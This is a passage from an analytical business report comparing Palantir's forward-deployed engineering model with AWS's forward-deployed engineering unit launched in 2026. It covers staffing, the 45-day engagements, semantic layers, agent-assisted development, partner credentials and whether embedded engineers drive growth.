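Palantir first automated the FDE's oldest duty, keeping installations running. Its deployment system, Apollo, sends updates to customers' installations, including those on classified networks with no internet connection. This let a small group of engineers look after nearly all installations, where each had once needed its own team. The upgrades they handled rose from 20,000 a week in the second quarter of 2019 to more than 41,000 a week in the second quarter of 2020.

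Next, Palantir shortened the pilot. In 2023 it launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects AI language models to a customer's ontology, and began holding "bootcamps" for potential customers. In a bootcamp, a customer's staff spend up to five days building a first application on their own data, with help from Palantir's engineers. In the insurer example, five engineers for five days would cost about $30,000, compared with $500,000 for the four-month pilot, so Palantir could afford many more failures.

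But a bootcamp doesn't always replace the pilot. On a call with investors in November 2026, Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, described an apparel company that attended an "agent camp", apparently a later version of the bootcamp. The company then signed up for a $2.5 million pilot, and later for a contract worth $11.5 million a year. Taylor gave three similar examples, according to 6ix's automated transcript, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In the largest, an industrial materials company went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year.

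All four customers paid for their pilots, whereas in 2019 Palantir had generally run pilots at its own expense. Charging for pilots changes the economics more than faster installation does. If the insurer paid $500,000 for its pilot, Palantir would lose nothing when the insurer walked away. However, Taylor chose successes and did not say how many pilots led to no further business.

Palantir has also automated part of the FDE's job. Its software agent, AI FDE, takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out in Foundry, for example by transforming data or adding to the ontology. The agent can do some of the building, but a customer still has to know what to ask for, and much of the work Palantir's engineers did on site was figuring that out.

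It is difficult to tell how much each of these changes saved. According to a summary in Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Palantir's sales staff shrank while revenue growth sped up. In the summary, management attributes this to customers adopting the product with less selling, and says that using AIP internally made the company's staff more productive. But a general rush to buy AI software would also let a company sell more with fewer people.

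### The profits of 2025 and 2026

In the third quarter of 2025, Palantir made a net profit of $476 million on revenue of about $1.2 billion, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, it made $1.128 billion on quarterly revenue of $2.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026). Net profit is calculated after deducting research, administration and stock pay, so the objections to contribution margin do not apply to it. Palantir now keeps almost half of its revenue as profit, which very few consultancies could do.

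Palantir had 139 customers at the end of 2020. In the third quarter of 2025 it had 911, according to *Palantir shares slide despite strong AI-driven revenue growth* (Mohanty and Panda, 2025). Its top twenty customers paid an average of $24.8 million each in 2019 and $146 million each in the year to September 2026.

American companies have driven the latest growth. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports that revenue from them rose 148% in a year to $984 million, passing revenue from the US government for the first time. Palantir expects total revenue of about $8.53 billion for 2026, eleven times its 2019 revenue. One sign that growth could slow is that the contracts it signed in the third quarter were worth $2.9 billion in total, only 6% more than a year earlier.

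### Did the engineers cause the growth?

The filings show that Palantir lost money on early customers but made a profit on them within a year or two, and that its revenue later grew much faster than it had before 2020. They do not show that embedded engineers caused this growth. Palantir has been embedding engineers since the 2000s, and for much of that time it grew moderately and lost money, so something else must have changed for revenue to nearly double in a year.

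One likely cause is demand for AI. Palantir's management credits "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that customers control, often with models trained further on their own data. Another likely cause is that the product had improved enough that customers needed less help with it. The engineers contributed to that improvement, since Foundry grew out of their work, but so did the research on which Palantir had spent at least $2 billion by the end of 2020.

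Results outside the United States also suggest that the method is not enough by itself. Palantir learned much of its industrial business in Toulouse, and in 2019 it earned 60% of its revenue abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, that share had fallen to 16%. The published figures imply that foreign revenue grew by about a quarter over the year, while American revenue grew by 119%. Palantir may have put fewer engineers on foreign accounts, but that would not show that engineers caused the faster American growth. The company says it tries to send its people, including FDEs, wherever it sees the best chance of growth, so accounts with many engineers could grow faster even if the engineers made little difference.

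Palantir gave US Army soldiers in Afghanistan free software and training, and its engineers supported them there. Many soldiers liked the result, and the engineers' work helped create demand for the software, which units in more than half of the Army's brigades requested. Yet Palantir earned only $51.9 million from its Army accounts between 2008 and September 2018, or about $5 million a year, because the Army preferred to commission its own system. Palantir needed a court ruling to turn the demand into substantial revenue. It sued, and in September 2018 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the Army had to consider existing commercial products first. By the end of 2020, Palantir had earned another $231.8 million from those accounts, about $100 million a year.

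## How does the AWS unit work?

AWS formed the unit on June 30, 2026 by bringing together under one management consultants, engineers and scientists who already worked on customers' AI projects, and it promised to add more. Francessca Vasquez, who leads the unit, said AWS had had "capabilities over the years" but had never gathered them in one business unit with a common way of working, Quartz reports.

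### The people

Vasquez, who leads the unit, is AWS's vice president of frontier AI engineering and services. Before the launch, she was vice president of professional services and agentic AI and led AWS's consulting business worldwide. In that role she wrote *Built from the inside out*, a blog post about how AWS's consultants had begun to work with AI agents. According to Constellation Research, AWS considers its FDEs an extension of core engineering and not a separate consulting unit. However, both Vasquez and much of the unit's method came from consulting.

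The unit also grew out of the Generative AI Innovation Center, whose engineers had spent three years building AI systems with customers such as BMW and Lyft. Taimur Rashid, a managing director in Vasquez's organisation, says AWS is now combining the scientific expertise it used there with software engineers who built AWS's own services. In *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners' 'Clear' Path Ahead* (2026), Haranas quotes him as saying that AWS has "already been doing this for the past three years". The unit therefore partly continues existing work under a new name and with a bigger budget.

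The unit started with hundreds of employees. AWS plans to increase that to "thousands", according to Bensinger, but gave no exact number. It will hire some from outside and move others from elsewhere in Amazon, which had cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October. One team specialises in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI models control.

Quartz reports that each customer gets a pod of about five or six engineers. Bensinger writes for Reuters that AWS sends "five to six pods of engineers" to customers. The wording is probably a slip, because six pods of six would occupy only 36 people in a unit of hundreds or thousands. In a job advert, AWS says that an FDE manager leads a pod, is responsible for 5 to 15 engineers and may run several engagements at once, which also fits small teams.

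### The billion dollars

AWS calls the $1 billion an initial commitment. Constellation Research lists what it covers:

- staff for the engineering teams
- market development funds, which vendors typically give partners to help them find and win customers
- investments in cash and in credits, which let a customer use AWS services without paying for them
- allocations for partners.

Amazon provides all the money. Partners, many of them consultancies, were due a share from the start, so the Miami Herald's statement that there were "no outside consulting firms" is misleading. In November, Julia Chen, who runs AWS's core partner organisation, confirmed that the $1 billion also pays for work that partners deliver alone or jointly with AWS. *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026) reports her remarks and AWS's sales for the third quarter of 2026, which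 were $46 billion, or $1 billion every two days.

$1 billion isn't a large budget for a unit of thousands. Exponent, an interview-coaching company, found base salaries of $168,000 to $262,000 in an Amazon advert for FDEs. At those rates, 2,000 engineers would cost $336 million to $524 million a year, before shares, travel and overheads. The $1 billion would cover those salaries for two to three years, with nothing left for credits or partners. AWS may be counting only additional spending, which would exclude the salaries of people it moves from other departments. Credits also cost AWS less than their face value, because it only has to run the computers.

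### How an engagement starts

A customer applies through its AWS account team, the staff who already manage its business with AWS. Amazon says the unit is for organisations that have finished experimenting and need AI to run real business processes, particularly in finance, government and other regulated fields. In *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption* (Dotson, 2026), Vasquez says the work now means taking on a whole business workflow "end-to-end". At the motor insurer, AWS would presumably want to build an agent that handles a claim from the driver's first report of the accident to the payment, rather than one that only summarises accident reports.

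AWS calls its method AI 45. Constellation Research describes it as 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the engagement, though the times vary by job. The engineers start with the customer's problem and work backwards to a solution.

The 45 days probably begin well after the first phone call, though the exact start isn't clear. Alla Simoneau, who heads the physical AI team, says in *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) that her engineers work with a customer on a problem both sides have already "qualified". Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology (WWT), a large AWS partner, told Haranas he thinks AWS's schedule is possible because customers who reach this stage have already made the big decisions, such as where to run the system and which model to use.

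Neither of them mentions getting access to data, which could take up nearly all of an 8-to-12-week pilot at Palantir. If the insurer's security team approves access before the pod arrives, 45 days might be enough to build a working claims agent. Otherwise, the pod could easily spend half that time negotiating for access and waiting.

### Agents write the code and people check it

The pod brings AI agents that write much of the software. Amazon calls the process the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle. Vasquez explains it in her post about the consulting business. A team there built a system, the Delivery Agent, to carry it out.

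Before the change, AWS's consultants wrote long documents about what the customer needed, debated the design in workshops and left testing and security checks to the end of each phase. Every handover caused a delay. Now the consultants write the requirements as a structured specification that both people and agents can read. They put design standards and lessons from past projects into "steering files", which the agents refer to as they work.

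A supervising agent divides the job among specialised agents for design, coding, security, testing and deployment. The engineers give well-defined tasks to several agents at once, and the agents test and correct their own code before a person reviews it. Agents make low-stakes decisions by themselves, while people set the priorities, check the quality and approve anything with serious consequences.

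The insurer's specification might state that a windscreen claim needs no assessor if the garage is on the trusted list. One agent would write the code for this rule while another wrote tests for it, including a claim from a garage that is not on the list. An engineer would review both. But someone would first have to learn about the list from the claims handlers.

AWS calls a group that works this way a "frontier team", and its favourite example comes from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (AWS, 2026) describes six engineers who finished in 76 days a project that AWS had scoped for 30 developers over 12 to 18 months. That is about 15 months of one person's work instead of 360 to 540, or 24 to 36 times less. The project was exceptional even by AWS's own account, which puts the productivity gain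 for such teams at 4.5 times, and at more than ten times only in some cases.

Those engineers were also working on Amazon's own product, while a pod at the insurer has to learn an unfamiliar business and connect systems it didn't build. The one customer Vasquez quotes in her post, a technology chief at LexisNexis, reports a more modest gain. The Delivery Agent and AWS's coding tool cut planning there from weeks to hours, but sped up code delivery by only 60%.

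### The semantic layer

An agent that can read the insurer's three systems still needs a description of how they fit together. AWS provides this in a semantic layer, a versioned map of the customer's data and concepts that agents consult. Brian Mitchell, a product director at AWS, told Constellation Research that AWS intends to install one in "probably almost all" of its engagements. The layer is kept in the customer's AWS account.

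AWS explains the general idea in a post about a partner's product. Like Palantir's ontology, the layer describes the things a business deals with, such as policies and claims, and records where each appears in the underlying databases. When an agent needs information about a claim, the layer translates the request into queries those databases can run. The data stays where it is, and nobody has to explain it again for the next agent.

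AWS announced its product for this, AWS Context, in June 2026. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026) says the software examines a company's databases and documents and infers what they contain, how they are related and which business rules apply. The software might connect a customer record in one database with transactions in another and a contract stored as a PDF.

The software can get these connections wrong. At the insurer, it might link the policy system's "holder" column to the claims system's "claimant" column, as if the two words meant the same thing, because many names appear in both. But a claimant can also be the other driver in an accident, who is insured elsewhere. An agent that relied on this link could look up the wrong policy or fail to find one.

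AWS therefore has people check the map. AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* describes how the customer's data stewards review the relationships the software has inferred, approve them for production, and add definitions and rules for use. A companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, points out contradictions for experts to resolve, because software cannot decide which definition is right. Shimmin's example is "net revenue", which sales and accounting departments define differently.

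The insurer's agents would send their queries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to data and tools. The system identifies the agent making each query and applies the customer's existing access rules, so the insurer could bar the claims agent from medical reports that a human handler may read. Agents built on models from Anthropic or OpenAI can use the map, and so can agents built with AWS's own tools.

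AWS Context uses the same technology as Amazon Quick, Amazon's AI assistant. Amazon says the technology made retrieval 29 percentage points more accurate for its own teams and improved token efficiency tenfold. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and customers usually pay by the token. An insurer with three old systems may or may not see similar gains, since much depends on how well its data is documented.

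AWS Context was also still in preview in August, two months after Amazon described a semantic layer as central to the new unit's work. The first customers must have used either an early version or something the engineers built for them.

A customer can export the map in Apache Iceberg, an open format that other companies' software can read. Shimmin, whose firm Futurum does research and advisory work for technology companies, thinks this removes an important objection to such products. If the insurer left AWS, it could keep the definitions its staff worked out, but it would still have to move or rebuild its agents.

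### Handing the system over

Amazon says its engineers plan their own departure from the start. The customer's engineers first observe the pod, then build alongside it and finally operate the system alone. When the pod leaves, the customer has:

- the working system and the map of its data
- runbooks, which are instructions for operating and repairing the system
- documents that explain the design
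- "internal champions", employees trained to carry on the work.

Forty-five days include about 32 working days, so if the three stages were equally long, the insurer's engineers would spend about two weeks in each. That might be enough to learn to change the list of trusted garages or investigate a wrong payment. Learning to build the next agent without help would probably take longer, particularly for staff who are also doing their normal jobs.

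The pod is not guaranteed to leave after 45 days. Mitchell said customers would have an exit strategy, but Constellation Research reports that AWS's engineers are likely to stay on for additional use cases, and AWS says in another job advert that FDEs "design, build, deploy, and run" customers' systems. These statements are compatible, because a customer could become self-sufficient on its first project while AWS's engineers work on the second.

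### Paying for results

Amazon says it structures deployments around "shared goals and business results, not billable hours". For the insurer, a business result might be settling windscreen claims in two days instead of ten. But AWS may mean something easier to achieve. Vasquez writes that the consulting business moved to fixed prices tied to "production-deployed business outcomes", which suggests that the outcome is at least partly a working system in production. If the new unit uses the same terms, AWS could earn its fee once the claims agent goes live, even if claims take as long to settle as before.

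Vasquez measures the unit's success by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills. Quartz quotes her calling speed the "currency" customers are always talking about. Speed is easier to measure than profit, and AWS has more control over it.

Fixed prices also give AWS a strong reason to finish on time. At the salaries Exponent found, six engineers cost about $125,000 to $195,000 in base pay for 45 days. If the job takes 90 days, that cost doubles and AWS pays the difference. AWS therefore has to choose its projects carefully and agree on exactly what it will deliver. If the insurer asks halfway through for the agent to handle stolen cars too, the pod has good reason to refuse or treat the request as a new project.

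### From "months to days" to 90 days

AWS has described the timescale in several ways. At the launch, Amazon promised to shorten deployments "from months to days", a phrase Vasquez had already used about the consulting business. The same day, she told Reuters that pods would go to customers for 45 days at a time. By October, AWS had a slogan, "Live in 45". Ruba Borno, who is in charge of AWS's partners worldwide, said it meant making sure that customers "get value in 45 days" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*).

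At the end of November, Chen said she expected projects by AWS and its partners to reach production in 45 to 90 days. In early December, Simoneau was still saying "call it 45 days" in an interview at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. (The interviewer's company is a paid media partner of the event.) Simoneau said that after 45 days the customer would have something that "can move into the real world". A robot at that stage could still need a lot of testing.

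These statements describe different things, so they do not prove that AWS's projects are running late. The June figure is the length of a visit, and the "value" mentioned in October could mean a useful prototype. Chen's range is a forecast for reaching production, which makes it the most useful for a customer making plans. The insurer should allow three months, plus the time it needs beforehand to approve the project and open its data.

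A project of 45 to 90 days would still be fast for a large company, and Vasquez may be right that such projects used to take much longer. But that is about one and a half to three months, and AWS continued to promise its partners working systems "in days, not months" in Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*.

### How many customers could AWS serve?

Suppose the unit has 2,000 engineers, the smallest number that "thousands" can reasonably mean. They work in pods of six, and each pod completes eight 45-day engagements a year:

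2,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 333 pods

333 pods × 8 engagements ≈ 2,700 engagements a year

This is an upper bound for a unit of that size, because it assumes that all 2,000 people write code in pods and that each pod starts a new project the day after finishing the last, with no time lost to holidays, training or overruns. If every project took 90 days, the total would fall to about 1,300. If a quarter of the staff were also managers or specialists outside the pods, it would be about 1,000. AWS started with hundreds of engineers, and 500 of them would complete fewer than 700 projects a year even under the most generous assumptions.

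The number of customers would be lower still, since some will have several projects. AWS could raise the total by hiring more people or using smaller pods, and its agents may eventually let three engineers do the work of six. For now, it can't meet demand by itself. Borno says there is "absolutely more demand than supply". AWS is training some of the more than 140,000 members of its partner network to do the same work.

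### Credentials for partners

Working with partners was not a new idea for AWS. Its Innovation Center already had a Partner Innovation Alliance, and AWS used it to pair software companies with partners that could help them build AI products. For the new unit, AWS first offered partners training and joint projects, and in October it added formal credentials. Engineers can follow three training pathways:

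- **Ground** covers a company's data, systems and business context. At the insurer, this would include matching customer records and recording which garages the handlers trust.
- **Orchestrate** covers agents, tools, workflows and recovery from errors. If the policy system is down, for example, the claims agent should wait or pass the case to a person instead of guessing.
- **Prove** covers evaluation, security and human control. An engineer would compare the agent's decisions with the handlers' and set a limit on the payments it can make alone.

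Each pathway has two levels, FDE Validated and FDE Advanced. Engineers earn the credentials by completing practical tasks in an AWS test environment. Attending a course or answering multiple-choice questions is not enough. Haranas reports that AWS holds partners to the same standard as its own FDEs.

A partner company can go further and apply for the FDE Competency, which AWS launched at re:Invent 2026. A competency is AWS's endorsement of a partner for a certain kind of work. To get this one, a partner must:

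- belong to one of two tiers of the partner network, Advanced or Premier
- already hold AWS's AI and Data competencies
- have a dedicated FDE practice with credentialed engineers
- show successful projects with AWS customers and a delivery method it can repeat.

AWS also expects each partner to build a "harness", a set of tools that its engineers can reuse across customers. It should contain models of the customer's industry, tests for agents and software that connects agents to data. The partner owns the harness permanently. For example, a partner that had built a claims agent for one insurer could start the next insurer's project with an existing model of policies, claims and garages.

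These requirements probably exclude most of the network. When AWS added agentic AI to its AI Competency in November 2025, it had validated 60 partners in the new categories, according to AWS (2025). More will have qualified since, and AWS says automated checks have cut its processing time for applications by 70%.

Chen says AWS created the competency because people kept asking what an FDE is and how good one has to be. Ray Wang, the chief executive of Constellation Research, says he is tired of "fake FDEs", and Val Henderson, who runs the AWS partner Caylent, warns against simply giving people a new title. But *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Caylent has about 125 FDEs and plans to move another 200 of its architects and engineers into the role. Henderson says they will get training first. Hands-on tests should help customers tell real FDEs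 from fake ones, although they are better suited to checking technical skill than the "customer IQ" Henderson also looks for.

Some partners are already supplying engineers for AWS's projects. Jay Modh, the chief executive of Intuitive.AI, told Haranas in October that his company had deployed about 42 FDEs in one month, enough to fill seven pods. They were working on projects for Fortune 100 companies, and Modh said Intuitive.AI and AWS were investing in the work and selling it together.

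### Is AWS competing with its partners?

Partners have reason to worry about the new unit. Many of them make their living building systems on AWS for its customers, and AWS now offers to do this itself, with engineers who helped create the underlying services. An ordinary consulting business would find that hard to match. AWS can also afford to earn little on the engineers' work if the customer then buys more computing, whereas a partner needs to profit from the work itself.

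AWS denies that it is competing with its partners. Mitchell says the unit complements them, and that they bring knowledge of particular industries. Rashid adds that partners already have customer relationships and can operate on a larger scale. TBR's *Forward-deployed Engineers* likewise describes AWS's approach as "ecosystem-oriented", and notes that large cloud companies are adding FDEs to sales operations that already include partners.

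The partners who have spoken publicly agree. Sepehr Noorizadeh, the president of BizCloud Experts, calls the unit a "force multiplier" in Haranas's *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’* (2026). He expects AWS's engineers to find a working solution quickly. Then "someone's going to have to go deploy it at scale", and he expects that to be a partner. At the insurer, AWS might build the agent for windscreen claims, and BizCloud might then extend it to every branch and type of claim.

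But these partners have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AWS. Noorizadeh worked there for four years before he joined BizCloud in April 2026, and he hopes to win customers jointly with AWS. Bushman says WWT will apply for the competency partly because it "unlocks funding mechanisms" and because AWS will bring qualified partners into its own projects. From 2027, AWS will also base its incentive payments to partners on how much AWS revenue they generate, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*. A partner losing business to the new unit would have little to gain from telling a trade magazine.

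The shortage of engineers is better evidence than the partners' statements. If AWS can manage at most a few thousand projects a year, it has to leave most of the work to others, and smaller customers may never get one of its pods. Competition is more likely over the large "strategic" customers that AWS mentions in its job adverts, because big partners want them most too. Competition would increase if AWS's engineers stayed for a second and third project, as Mitchell expects, because Noorizadeh is counting on that work.

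## What did AWS carry over from Palantir, and what did it change?

Journalists presented the AWS unit as a copy of Palantir's. According to the Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit*, Amazon decided to take Palantir's model and "run it at cloud scale". But Amazon doesn't mention Palantir in its announcement, and it says it has been building AI systems for customers since 2017.

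### Did AWS copy Palantir?

Amazon's announcement and job adverts contain no direct evidence of copying, such as an executive crediting Palantir or a former Palantir employee who helped design the unit. The leaders Amazon has named were already at AWS. Vasquez ran its consulting business, and Sri Elaprolu, who heads the Innovation Center, has worked at AWS since January 2013, according to ITPro's *Inside AWS’ support for customer AI adoption*. The nearest thing to a link is in a job advert, Amazon's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager, AWS Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026), which lists managing engineers in "customer-facing or forward-deployed environments" as a preferred qualification. Palantir's managers would have that experience, as would many other people.

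AWS borrowed the name at least eleven months before it formed the unit. In July 2025, Rashid described the Innovation Center's staff as "AI strategists, and forward-deployed engineers" in SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands its Generative AI Innovation Center with $100M investment* (2025). CIO Dive reported that AWS also announced that month that it was "advancing forward deployed engineering". Before the launch, AWS's consulting arm was advertising for a forward-deployed engineer with a Top Secret clearance, which suggests the kind of government work Palantir had created the role for. But the term was spreading through the AI industry by then. *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (Constantin, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier adopters, so AWS may have been following them as much as Palantir.

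AWS also knew Palantir as a business partner. Foundry can run on AWS's computers, and two Palantir FDEs and two AWS architects wrote a blog post about connecting it to AWS's machine-learning tools, apparently in the early 2020s. The post, *How Palantir Foundry Helps Customers Build and Deploy AI-Powered Decision-Making Applications* (Higgins, Powell and colleagues), explains the ontology and calls it Palantir's "unique semantic model". Some people at AWS therefore knew about both the job title and the ontology years before AWS began installing semantic layers. This does not show that AWS took the idea from Palantir. Software companies had been using semantic layers to give database columns business names since the 1990s.

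The timing mostly supports Amazon's account. By July 2025 the Innovation Center was already completing some projects in 45 days and teaching customers to manage without it. *Amazon's AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers* (Kell, 2025) reports that about 100 employees of AWS and Cox Automotive split into six teams at Cox's office that summer to work on AI agents. Amazon later listed Cox among the new unit's customers. AWS most likely expanded a consulting practice it already had and adopted Palantir's vocabulary, and perhaps some of its methods, as they became fashionable.

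### What is similar and what is different

| Feature | Palantir | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work inside the customer | Yes, at first three or four days a week | Yes, with 30–50% travel |
| Production code | Yes | Yes, with AI agents writing much of it |
| Shared model of the customer's data | Ontology, including the actions people can take | Semantic layer, which agents consult |
| Route from field to product | Product engineers turned FDEs' solutions into general features of one platform | FDEs and their managers pass lessons to the teams behind many services |
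| Team roles | FDEs and deployment strategists | Pods of engineers; strategists in the Innovation Center |
| Length of stay | Months, sometimes years | About 45 days, possibly repeated |
| Exit | Not planned at first; customers learned to build for themselves from about 2020 | Planned from the start |
| Payment | Pilots, at first mostly free, then a contract for the platform | Fixed price tied to an outcome, plus usage of AWS |
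| What the vendor ultimately sells | Its own data platform | Computing, storage, models and other cloud services |

Embedding and production code carried over with little change. Even the travel is similar, since Palantir now tells applicants to expect 25–50%.

The shared data models serve the same basic purpose, but Palantir's ontology covers what people can do as well as what exists, so a worker at Airbus could mark a job as finished in it. AWS describes its layer mainly as a place where agents look up information, and an agent would presumably use another tool to pay a claim.

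The companies also find the definitions differently. In Ganesh's account, Palantir's field engineers learned a customer's nouns and verbs by listening to people. For example, he says, a product team can use "daily active users" to mean people who use the product well, while a security team means everyone who logged in. AWS's software infers definitions from databases and documents, and the customer's staff correct them. This is faster, but the software may miss a difference that exists only in how people talk.

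AWS has a job that resembles Palantir's deployment strategist, or Echo. In August 2026, Amazon advertised for "business-oriented technologists" with good interpersonal skills and some technical depth (*Senior Generative AI Strategist, Generative AI Innovation Center*, 2026). These strategists work with customers and with AWS's sales and service teams to design programmes for particular industries, whereas Echoes stayed close to the users at one customer. AWS has not said whether every pod includes a strategist.

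The Innovation Center tries to find the right problem in a workshop of several hours with the customer's business leaders, technologists and data stewards. According to Elaprolu, these people have sometimes never met to discuss the project. He wants to know whether they agree on the problem, because the business side often asks for something the technology can't yet do, or the technologists want to experiment with something the business side doesn't care about. The workshop could prevent a lot of wasted work. But at the motor insurer, possibly none of these people would know about the handlers' list of trusted garages. The pod would still have to sit with the handlers, and it has 45 days to do that and build the system.

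### 45 days instead of a year

Coding agents only partly explain AWS's 45-day deadline. When the Innovation Center opened in 2023, some projects took six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days) to reach production, according to Kell, so 45 days was already within the range. The projects have probably become harder since then, though. Rashid recalls that customers in 2023 mostly wanted chatbots, whereas the new unit takes on whole workflows.

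The manufacturer Jabil deployed a shop-floor assistant in three weeks with help from AWS's Innovation Center. The assistant draws on more than 1,700 policies and specifications in several languages, and SiliconANGLE reports that it shortened troubleshooting. Jabil's information was already in documents, and Amazon already had a product, Amazon Q, that could answer questions about them. At Airbus, the information was in SAP tables that few people could read, and Qureshi spent a year or more in the factories learning what it meant.

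However, being on site can produce results quickly. One of Ganesh's customers received about a terabyte of data a day as CSV files, which are plain tables that a spreadsheet program can open. Engineers wanted to switch to Parquet, a format that costs less to store and process. An employee who checked data quality opposed the switch for about a year, even though the engineers repeatedly explained the benefits.

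Then someone visited her office. She checked the data by downloading files to her Windows computer and double-clicking them to look through the rows, but she had no program that could open a Parquet file that way. The team wrote one that night, and the customer approved the switch within two days. Ganesh thinks processing time fell from 17 hours to about two, though he isn't sure of the figures. A pod sitting next to the right person could have found this problem in its first week.

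Palantir's longer stays also gave engineers time to wait for access to data, and to win the customer's trust through small successes and hear about bigger problems. AWS depends on the customer to do much of this before the pod arrives. Stevens quotes Simoneau calling her team an "extended bench" of the customer's own scientists and engineers. That description fits only a customer that already has such staff and has given them a problem to work on.

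The short engagement therefore removes part of what made Palantir's version work, the search for a problem the customer has not identified. A customer that has already chosen the right problem loses little, but the insurer might ask AWS for an agent that reads accident reports, get a good one in 45 days, and never learn that most of its delays come from sending windscreen claims to assessors. The deadline also prevents a pod from spending months on easy work to please a middle manager, as some Palantir teams did.

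### Leaving on purpose

Palantir and AWS differ less than they seem to in whether they stay with a customer, although Palantir made its money by expanding its business with existing customers and AWS says it plans to leave. Palantir also taught customers to build for themselves from about 2020, and it earned more from a customer that needed fewer engineers, as long as the customer kept paying for the platform. AWS's engineers are supposed to look for more work before they leave. In its job advert for FDEs, AWS tells them to "identify systemic opportunities to expand AI adoption across the customer organization".

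AWS also keeps earning revenue from a customer after a pod leaves, so it can afford to withdraw its engineers. Vasquez told CIO Dive that the goal is for AI agents to keep running at the customer long after the engineers have gone, which means the customer keeps paying AWS for computing.

The customer no longer has an engineer who must live with the result. Ganesh advises FDEs to settle who will answer when a system breaks, and to ask whether it is likely to cause a call at two in the morning six months later. An engineer who expects to receive that call builds more carefully than one who will be at another company by then. AWS's runbooks and trained "champions" help, but the customer has to deal with any problems itself.

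Elaprolu also told Kell that if a customer puts a system into production and few people use it, "you just lost all of the ROI" (return on investment). The Innovation Center therefore works on getting employees to accept a new tool. But habits take time to form, and much of the evidence about whether employees keep using the tool may arrive after day 45. At the insurer, handlers might use the claims agent while the pod is in the room and go back to their spreadsheet a month later. Jabil also needed guidance on controlling costs and running its assistant more efficiently as it began to adopt it.

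Customers with strong technical teams will find it easiest to take over when AWS's engineers leave. Cox Automotive's chief product officer has more than 500 data scientists, who can presumably maintain and improve what AWS helped them build. The insurer may have only a handful of engineers, all busy with the old systems.

Some customers keep coming back. By December 2025, GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, had worked with the Innovation Center for two years on projects that its vice president for AI called "a little bit more risky" than usual. A series of short engagements could restore some of what AWS gives up by leaving, especially if the same engineers return, though AWS doesn't promise that they will.

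### Where the lessons go

Palantir's FDEs worked mostly around one platform, so the company knew which product a lesson from the field applied to. AWS has many services, each with its own engineers and customers. If the pod at the insurer finds that AWS Context misses rules that exist only in spreadsheets, the team responsible for AWS Context could fix that. But if the agent fails because of how three services interact, each service's team can reasonably think another team should fix it.

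Amazon does want lessons from FDEs' work to reach its products. It expects senior FDE managers to "influence AWS product roadmaps based on patterns observed across customers", and ordinary FDEs to report what they learn. At least one AWS group, Field Innovation, has a direct route from field to product. It seems to be an older model, and AWS describes it as an FDE team that works with customers and service teams and ships commercial products for security, search and monitoring.

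AWS pods can influence products, but they have less power than Palantir gave its field staff. Palantir rarely let anyone manage a product without first succeeding as an FDE, while an AWS service team can hear a pod's request and decide that it matters to too few customers. That would often be the right decision, because a service with very many users shouldn't change to suit one customer.

Much of what pods learn may also stay outside AWS's products. Amazon promises that "each customer project compounds intelligence for their next", so the customer keeps the knowledge. When a partner does the work, the partner keeps it in its own harness, which according to Pinapala "compounds expertise with every engagement". This helps those customers and partners, but a second insurer will benefit from AWS's work with the first only if someone passes on what was learned. Palantir's second customer benefited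 from the first because Palantir built the lesson into Foundry.

AWS may not need the lessons as much as Palantir did. According to Ganesh, Palantir's early FDEs had to discover a product that did not yet exist. Once Foundry existed, later FDEs connected customers' data to it and helped sell it. AWS already has products and customers, so its unit resembles the later FDEs. AWS also earns money whenever the claims agent runs on its computers, even if nobody can reuse the agent's code. Palantir could not have survived long that way, because it had to sell a better platform.

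### Sankar's warning about imitation

Shyam Sankar argued in April 2025 that other companies would destroy the method by copying its outward form. TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (2025) summarises his view as a warning against "cargo-culting", which means copying how something looks without what makes it work.

Sankar's example is the Echo role. When former Palantir employees describe it at their new companies, people there say it sounds like customer success, the software industry's name for helping customers get more out of what they have bought. Sankar says the Echo role is different because Palantir's people had total ownership of the implementation. He credits that ownership for the feedback, the quality and the improvement, and says that a company without it has only a veneer.

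An engineer responsible for the whole result has to build any feature the product lacks or get headquarters to build it, while one responsible only for installing the product can report the missing feature and move on. Ganesh saw this when the Phoenix storage system failed and his team, with no other team to call, had to learn what customers' data really looked like. Sankar later summed this up by calling forward-deployed engineering a product strategy and not a role, in a post that Ganesh showed in his talk.

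Sankar has an interest in saying that rivals can't copy Palantir, and he was speaking more than a year before AWS launched its unit. But Orosz (2026), writing in *The Pulse* in May about the demand for FDEs at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also thought the latest version of the role looked like a consultant's.

AWS advertises the job as one in which engineers "own outcomes end-to-end", from the prototype to a system that runs across the customer's company, but in practice it divides the responsibility. The customer and the account team choose the problem in advance, the customer's staff run the system after the handover, and a partner may extend it to the rest of the company. If the insurer is processing claims no faster after a year, each party can blame another.

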